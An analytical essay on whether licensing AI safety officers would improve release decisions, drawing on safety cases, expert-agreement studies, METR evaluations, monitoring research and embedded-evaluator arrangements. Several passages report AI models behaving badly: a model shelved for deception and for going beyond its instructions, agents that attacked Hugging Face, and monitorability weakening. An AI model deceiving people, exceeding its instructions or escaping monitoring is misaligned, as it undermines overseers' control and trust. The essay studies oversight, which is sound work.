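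One example is a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried, because its abilities stay below danger levels that experts have set. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside testers, and a forecast of how far better prompts and tools could improve the model after release. If the model improves more than forecast, the developer has to write a new case.

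This sketch would make a good exam question, because candidates could find its weak point without knowing anything about the model. No practical number of tests can show directly that a yearly risk is below one in ten million. The figure depends on whether the experts are right that a model below their danger levels is safe, so a good candidate would ask how they chose those levels. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that the case would be sound.

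Other industries adopted safety cases after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s showed that following design rules was not enough. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that little empirical evidence supports this view. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review.

Training could produce better reviewers, but it can't supply arguments that nobody has found yet. Once a model reaches a danger level, as OpenAI's Astra did for hacking in September 2026, its developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous and has to show that its safeguards will hold. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

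### How often experts agree

Examiners also need experts who agree on the answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement among ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. The researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals for safety research from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The paper measured agreement by how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside their discussion pair.

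| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| 92 pairs selected for strong confidence and a large gap in scores | 77% |

Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so the researchers' ordinary judgements barely predicted their colleagues'. Discussion seems to have helped only when someone ended up strongly confident, which happened in less than a fifth of the comparisons. The 77% is the best available figure for clear cases, but agreement is likely to be lower on cases nobody had selected. A stricter calculation gives 83%, though it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

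The researchers also had only 90 minutes to read each batch of 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss it, or ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair, and more time might have increased agreement.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. An exam could reduce both problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. An examiner who marked one side of those disagreements wrong would only be testing whether candidates agreed with them.

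Safety officers would probably agree more often than this about finished evaluations, which contain data and sometimes obvious mistakes. No published study appears to have tested whether they do, although it would be cheap to give twenty experienced evaluators the same file and compare their decisions.

Experts can remain uncertain even with excellent access to the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A fair exam question on evidence like this would ask for the competing interpretations and a test that could separate them. The question might be difficult to write,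 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How fast the methods age

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes how METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14.

Within weeks, the best models could do almost all of the expanded set. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, called it nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in early March. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, an officer who signed off based on the 12-hour estimate would have ignored the interval,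 which extends well past 24.

The estimates also depended on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that a rise from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

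A syllabus that listed METR's January figures would have been out of date by spring. But the critics' methods were ordinary, such as dropping an assumption to see what changes or asking how well the human times were measured. Candidates could learn these methods on old data and still use them on next year's models.

Replacing an outgrown test is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

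Monitoring has a similar problem. Developers use other AI models and ordinary security tools to watch what an agent does and stop it before it causes harm. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. What an officer learned about which monitors are reliable might be out of date within a year.

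### A minimum standard before a mature science

None of this rules out a minimum standard. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, argues that professional standards start as crude rules against the worst practices and become more sophisticated later, as they did in medicine. She thinks AI already has material for such rules, including basic statistics, tests for bias, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A law can require red-teaming but can't keep up with what counts as doing it thoroughly. Sharma would therefore leave the details, including whether to have an exam, to a licensing body made up of AI engineers.

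The American midwifery laws are good evidence for her view, since maternal deaths fell even where states required only basic instruction, such as how to keep clean. But doctors already understood how infection spread, so these crude rules rested on well-established science. AI has a few rules that are about as secure. An officer shouldn't accept a test in which the model lacked tools that its users will have, or treat a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. Nobody can yet say with the same confidence how good a monitor has to be.

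An exam that went beyond such rules could keep weak methods in use. Officers who had spent months learning a method would be reluctant to give it up, and a company could defend a bad release by saying that its officer had followed the approved procedure. Developers would also have a reason to train their models to do well on the tests named in the syllabus. American business schools could drop Taylor's methods quickly because no law required schools to teach them. Accountants have taken much longer to loosen a legal requirement that Florida introduced in 1983.

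UK AISI seems to be in no hurry to set binding rules. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concedes that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards.

The risk of freezing weak methods is a good reason to keep the main exam narrow, but not to wait for a mature science while companies keep releasing models. A licensing body could put the lasting skills in the main exam and cover current methods in a short test that officers retake every year or more often. Reactor operators take a written exam every two years, which would be too infrequent here. By Cotra's account, time horizons doubled nearly twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and even at that pace they would grow more than tenfold in two years.

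### Forty-five years of releases

Even a sensible exam might not improve anyone's decisions, and counting real failures would be a very slow way to find out. Suppose certified officers approve 50 releases a year and uncertified officers approve another 50, and that serious failures follow 1% of the certified officers' approvals and 2% of the others'. The certified group would then average one serious failure every two years, and the uncertified group one every year.

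If certification made no difference, a failure would be equally likely to come from either group. At these rates, two-thirds of failures come from the uncertified officers. Telling the two situations apart is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does, known as 80% power. The number of failures they need is about

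((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.47) / 0.167)² ≈ 68.

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% error rate and 80% power. The 0.5 and 0.47 are the standard deviations of a single toss of the fair coin and the biased one, and 0.167 is the gap between one-half and two-thirds.

The two groups together have 1.5 failures a year, so 68 failures would take about 45 years. By then, about 45 releases signed off by uncertified officers and 23 signed off by certified officers would have gone seriously wrong. The exam would have changed greatly over that time, and it might not explain the difference anyway, since careful companies might have been more likely to hire certified officers. Making the certificate compulsory would end the comparison, because there would be no uncertified officers left.

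### Planted faults

Simulated reviews would be far quicker. Examiners would give officers realistic files, some with a deliberate fault, such as a test that left out the model's web search or a safety case that relied on results from an older version of the model. Suppose certified officers found 80% of the faults and uncertified officers found 60%. By a similar calculation, about 80 faults in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Thirty officers in each group, with three faulty files each, would supply 90. A few more would be wise, because the same officer's results tend to be similar from file to file.

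Some files should contain no fault. Otherwise an officer who objected to everything would get full marks, though in practice that officer would delay safe models and teach colleagues to ignore warnings.

People are more careful when they know they are taking a test. A regulator could measure everyday diligence much better than an announced test does by planting faults in real files, without saying which files, and revealing them before any release. This would need the developer's cooperation and a reliable way to remove every planted fault, because one left behind could mislead whoever made the final decision.

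A serious limitation of planted faults is that examiners can plant only the kinds of mistake they already know about. The operators at Three Mile Island had trained on a simulator that couldn't reproduce the accident they later faced. Adding cases from recent incidents would help, but a high score would still show only that an officer could find familiar faults. That is worth knowing about somebody who approves models, and the regulator could find it out within months.

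### When AI does the reviewing

A frontier model's test results can run to thousands of transcripts, more than any officer can read. AI systems will do much of the reading and may draft the assessment too. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI has made "competent-looking judgment" easy to produce, so a polished assessment is no longer good evidence of a competent author. He adds that licensing has no way to describe what a credential means when the licensed person didn't produce the substance of the work.

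Lovén suggests several ways to adapt. One is a narrow credential for a single AI-assisted way of working. His precedent is aviation, where a pilot needs a type rating for particular aircraft as well as a general certificate. Another is to make signers strictly liable for AI output, even if they weren't careless. A third is to have an auditor certify the whole process. Strict liability would determine who pays for a mistake, but it wouldn't help an officer find one.

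Suppose a safety officer has to check 10,000 test transcripts, 50 of which show dangerous behaviour. An AI reviewer flags 45 of the 50, along with some false alarms. If the officer reads only the flagged transcripts, she will never see the other five. If she also reads 200 of the rest at random, she has only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. She would do better to mix in 50 other transcripts she already knows are dangerous and count how many the AI reviewer flags. If it flags 45, she can estimate that it also misses about a tenth of the original dangerous transcripts, assuming they are no harder to spot.

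The officer's skill would then lie in checking the reviewer. *TASTE* gives an example of a check that needs no special knowledge. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. An officer could discover this in minutes by asking the same question with the proposals in each order. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers themselves.

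That gap may not last. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. If AI reviewers become better than people at finding faults, an officer who overrules them on instinct could make the decision worse.

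A written exam would reveal less and less about candidates, because a current model could probably answer most of the questions. Banning AI from the exam room would ensure that the answers were the candidates' own, but it would test them on working without AI, which nobody in the job does any more. The examiners could instead give every candidate an AI reviewer's report on a faulty evaluation. The report would be fluent and mostly right but would miss the fault. Candidates could use any AI tools they liked to check it, and would fail if they signed off on the evaluation.

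## Could a certified employee stop a release?

Imagine that a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday its safety officer, who earned the top mark in her licensing exam, reads the results of a biological-risk test. She notices that the testers ran the model without web search, which its users will have. Repeating the test with web search would take three weeks. She tells the head of product that the result proves nothing, but he still releases the model on Thursday.

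The exam correctly showed that the employee was competent to judge the test. But she had no authority to stop a release, because the company's rules let her advise on it but left the decision to somebody else.

Now suppose a law forbids any release without her signature. She has the authority to stop one, but the head of product decides her bonus, and she owns $2 million of company shares that could lose value if a competitor gets to market first. She can still refuse to sign, but she could lose a lot of money by doing so. She isn't independent of her employer, however well she did on the exam.

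### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Developers sometimes stop their own releases. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the press two reasons: the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that gives the same reasons and adds that the problems appeared in internal testing.

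Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Under OpenAI's framework, specialists recommend and the leadership decides, so the leadership probably accepted a recommendation. If so, the case shows that safety staff can prevail when executives are willing to listen. It is weak evidence of what happens when they aren't, and outsiders seldom hear about objections that executives overruled.

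Cancelling this model may also have been fairly easy. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. A harder test would be a popular model that endangered people other than its customers. OpenAI's decision in August was closer to that. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company paused some work because the upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, while it and Anthropic were both preparing to go public.

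The power to stop a release can also come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before its public release. OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Apollo says tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem. An officer whose signature was required only at release could not have prevented the attack by refusing to sign.

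### A licence as a reason to refuse

Sharma wants to move control over the design of AI systems from companies to engineers. One of her examples is the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for hospitals within months, and built, tested and deployed some in under four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in the tools' training and testing, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients.

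A licence might have helped an engineer on one of those projects resist a four-week deadline. The argument for this has three premises, and Sharma's proposal includes a rule to support each.

1. The standard is clear enough for both the engineer and the manager to see that an order would breach it. Sharma would make technical and ethical guidelines mandatory.
2. An engineer who breaches the standard can lose the licence, and with it her livelihood. Obeying the order is therefore more dangerous to her than refusing.
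3. The employer can't give the work to somebody without a licence. Sharma would allow only qualified people to build AI.

If all of this holds, a manager gains nothing by firing the engineer, because any replacement would have the same reason to refuse.

The standard would be clear in some cases, such as the missing web search. But many refusals would be about whether the evidence was strong enough, and a manager could find another expert who honestly thought it was. The threat of losing the licence also depends on someone discovering the breach, which is unlikely unless a regulator inspects approvals.

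The premise about replacement is the weakest, because an employer doesn't need an unlicensed person if it can find a more agreeable licensed one. Suppose a developer has five licensed officers, and each would independently refuse a doubtful model four times out of five. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a manager who asked them one after another would get a signature about two times in three. A licensing law could prevent this by making one officer's refusal binding on the others until someone outside the company reviews it.

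Sharma also describes customary care as a "malpractice shield". Professionals sued for malpractice usually have a defence if they did what competent colleagues customarily do. This defence would protect an officer who refused to sign a test below the usual standard, but also one who signed a poor test that met the standard. That is a serious drawback while the standard is low.

European drug manufacturers already work under a rule much like the one Sharma needs. Before they can sell a batch of medicine, a "qualified person" with the education and experience the law requires must certify it. This person is often an employee, which shows that a commercial company can function when an employee has a legal veto. But a batch of tablets has a written specification, and a laboratory can measure whether it contains the right dose. An officer who refused to sign for a frontier model could rarely justify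 her refusal to her boss so simply.

### Few places to go

Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that good intentions do little to help AI developers resist constant pressure from management to cut costs and put the company first. Doctors feel similar pressure, but they have a patient whose interests come first and strict rules to support them. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and those who put the public before the company will often suffer serious personal consequences.

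Mittelstadt was criticising voluntary ethical principles, not a licence. He says software engineering lacks legal recognition as a profession partly because it has no licensing, so Sharma's proposal would address part of his objection. But the pressure would remain, because executives who answer to shareholders would still control licensed officers' pay and promotion.

The small number of employers makes this worse. A doctor who falls out with one hospital can usually apply to another or open a practice. A safety officer for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen possible employers, and all of them would probably hear why she had left her last job.

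A shortage of licensed officers could also help her. If the law required them and only sixty people qualified, a developer that fired her would struggle to find a replacement. This advantage would last only as long as licences were hard to get, so developers would have a reason to lobby for an easier exam.

A professional body outside the firm could considerably strengthen the position of a certified employee who refuses to sign off on a release. It could write the standard, decide within days whether her refusal was justified, pay for her lawyer, and discipline a colleague who signed in her place. The head of product would then have to argue with that body instead of a subordinate. Mittelstadt credits boards, licensing schemes and codes of conduct with helping medicine turn its principles into practice.

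But no professional body could make a company promote her or invite her to the meetings where executives set the schedule. The body might also struggle to stay independent, since almost all its members would work for the same dozen companies. Funding it through a compulsory levy on developers would at least stop any of them from threatening to withdraw their money.

### What the law protects now

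California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report concerns to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company.

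A law that protects people who report a specific danger might not protect the officer who noticed the missing web search. She knows only that the test can't show whether the model is dangerous. An inadequate test would probably be one of the most common good reasons for refusing to sign.

An older California law forbids employers to punish a worker for refusing to take part in something that would violate a statute or regulation. If the employee signing off on a release needed a licence, and the licensing statute made it illegal to sign without adequate evidence, the California law should protect her if she refused to do so. A legal licence would therefore have a practical advantage over a voluntary certificate, even if the profession never developed a strong culture of its own.

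Protection against retaliation doesn't let a certified employee stop a release. If the company fired her, she could sue and might win two years later, but the company could release the model within days.

### Outsiders with a desk inside

Developers have started to invite outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give METR's staff employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero writes that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

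Anthropic also says that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, a standard that no safety officer on its payroll could meet.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

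| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; researchers who can give context | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
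| What the assessors can say about limits | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

Critics of OpenAI's programme focus on whom the assessors can talk to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem free to speak to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

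Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a safety officer told Apollo that a manager had overruled her, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited Apollo's conclusions. Some check on hearsay is reasonable, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, but this rule lets the company decide whether to confirm a complaint about itself.

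The arrangement at Anthropic has already produced a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. An employee would have found it hard to publish that conclusion. METR was also free to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted much of its evidence.

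In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered the title question in September with a flat no. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

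Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that the evaluators have less power, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. But the flat no looks too strong after November, because an outsider that publicly disagrees with a company is some check on it even without a veto.

OpenAI's assessors also depend on the company's goodwill. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it has a reason to be tactful because it hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, and the two haven't settled the details. Goodfire's position is more awkward because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

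### Who picks the verifier

A dispute over independent verification organisations (IVOs), such as those in the FRONTIER Act, centres on who pays them. Supporters such as Gillian Hadfield, who calls the idea "regulatory markets", argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any government agency and that competition will keep their standards up to date. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that in most of these plans the developer chooses and pays the verifier.

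Competition could make that worse. If five verifiers shared a dozen developers equally, each would have two or three clients, and losing one would cost it about 40% of its income. A developer wouldn't need to ask for leniency, because the verifier could work out how much it stood to lose.

Evidence from another industry supports the critics. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment shows that auditors' reports depend on how they get their work, although it changed several things at once and pollution is much easier to measure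 than the danger of an AI model.

Some American states are acting while the debate continues. Connecticut passed a law this spring that lets a state department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot. Certification by an IVO will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. A Californian bill, SB 813, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed this year. Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea.

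AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by getting it wrong. This gives insurers a better incentive than a fee gives verifiers, but only up to the policy limit. If a disaster costing $500 billion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss to society is $500 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million a year, and will decide how much to spend on inspections based on that smaller figure.

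A safety officer is an extreme case of a verifier that the developer chooses and pays, because she has only one client. A licensing body could avoid this by employing the officers itself, paying them from a levy and posting them to developers for a few years at a time. They would be as independent of the company as embedded assessors are, and the law could give them the veto that embedded assessors lack. Developers could reasonably object that officers would carry secrets from one competitor to the next. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove information that could speed up other developers. Longer postings and a waiting period between rivals would reduce that risk, but officers would also need time to learn each company's systems.

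### One name on the form

Mittelstadt observes that large teams build AI systems and that there may be no one who understands the whole system. When something goes wrong, investigators can rarely trace the problem to one person or action, so he thinks responsibility has to cover the whole network of people who shaped the system. Requiring one person's signature seems to place responsibility on that person alone.

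There is still a good case for a single signature. When forty people contribute to an assessment, each can assume that someone else checked the awkward part, but the person who signs knows she will have to answer for it. Britain's regime for senior managers in finance relies on the same idea and applies to people senior enough to change what the firm does.

A developer could instead give the job to somebody junior. It could send her a 400-page file one evening, ask for her signature by morning, and tell reporters after an accident that a certified officer had approved the model. She might deserve some of the blame, but less than the people who set the deadline. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees cause through carelessness at work, so her signature wouldn't free the company from lawsuits. It could still protect the executives' reputations, and a regulator who saw her name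 on the form might not investigate anyone else.

Whether a signature focuses responsibility or shifts it therefore depends largely on how much the signer controlled. A licensing law could require the approval file to record when she received the evidence, which further tests she asked for, and who refused them. In the case of the missing web search, the file would name both her and the head of product.
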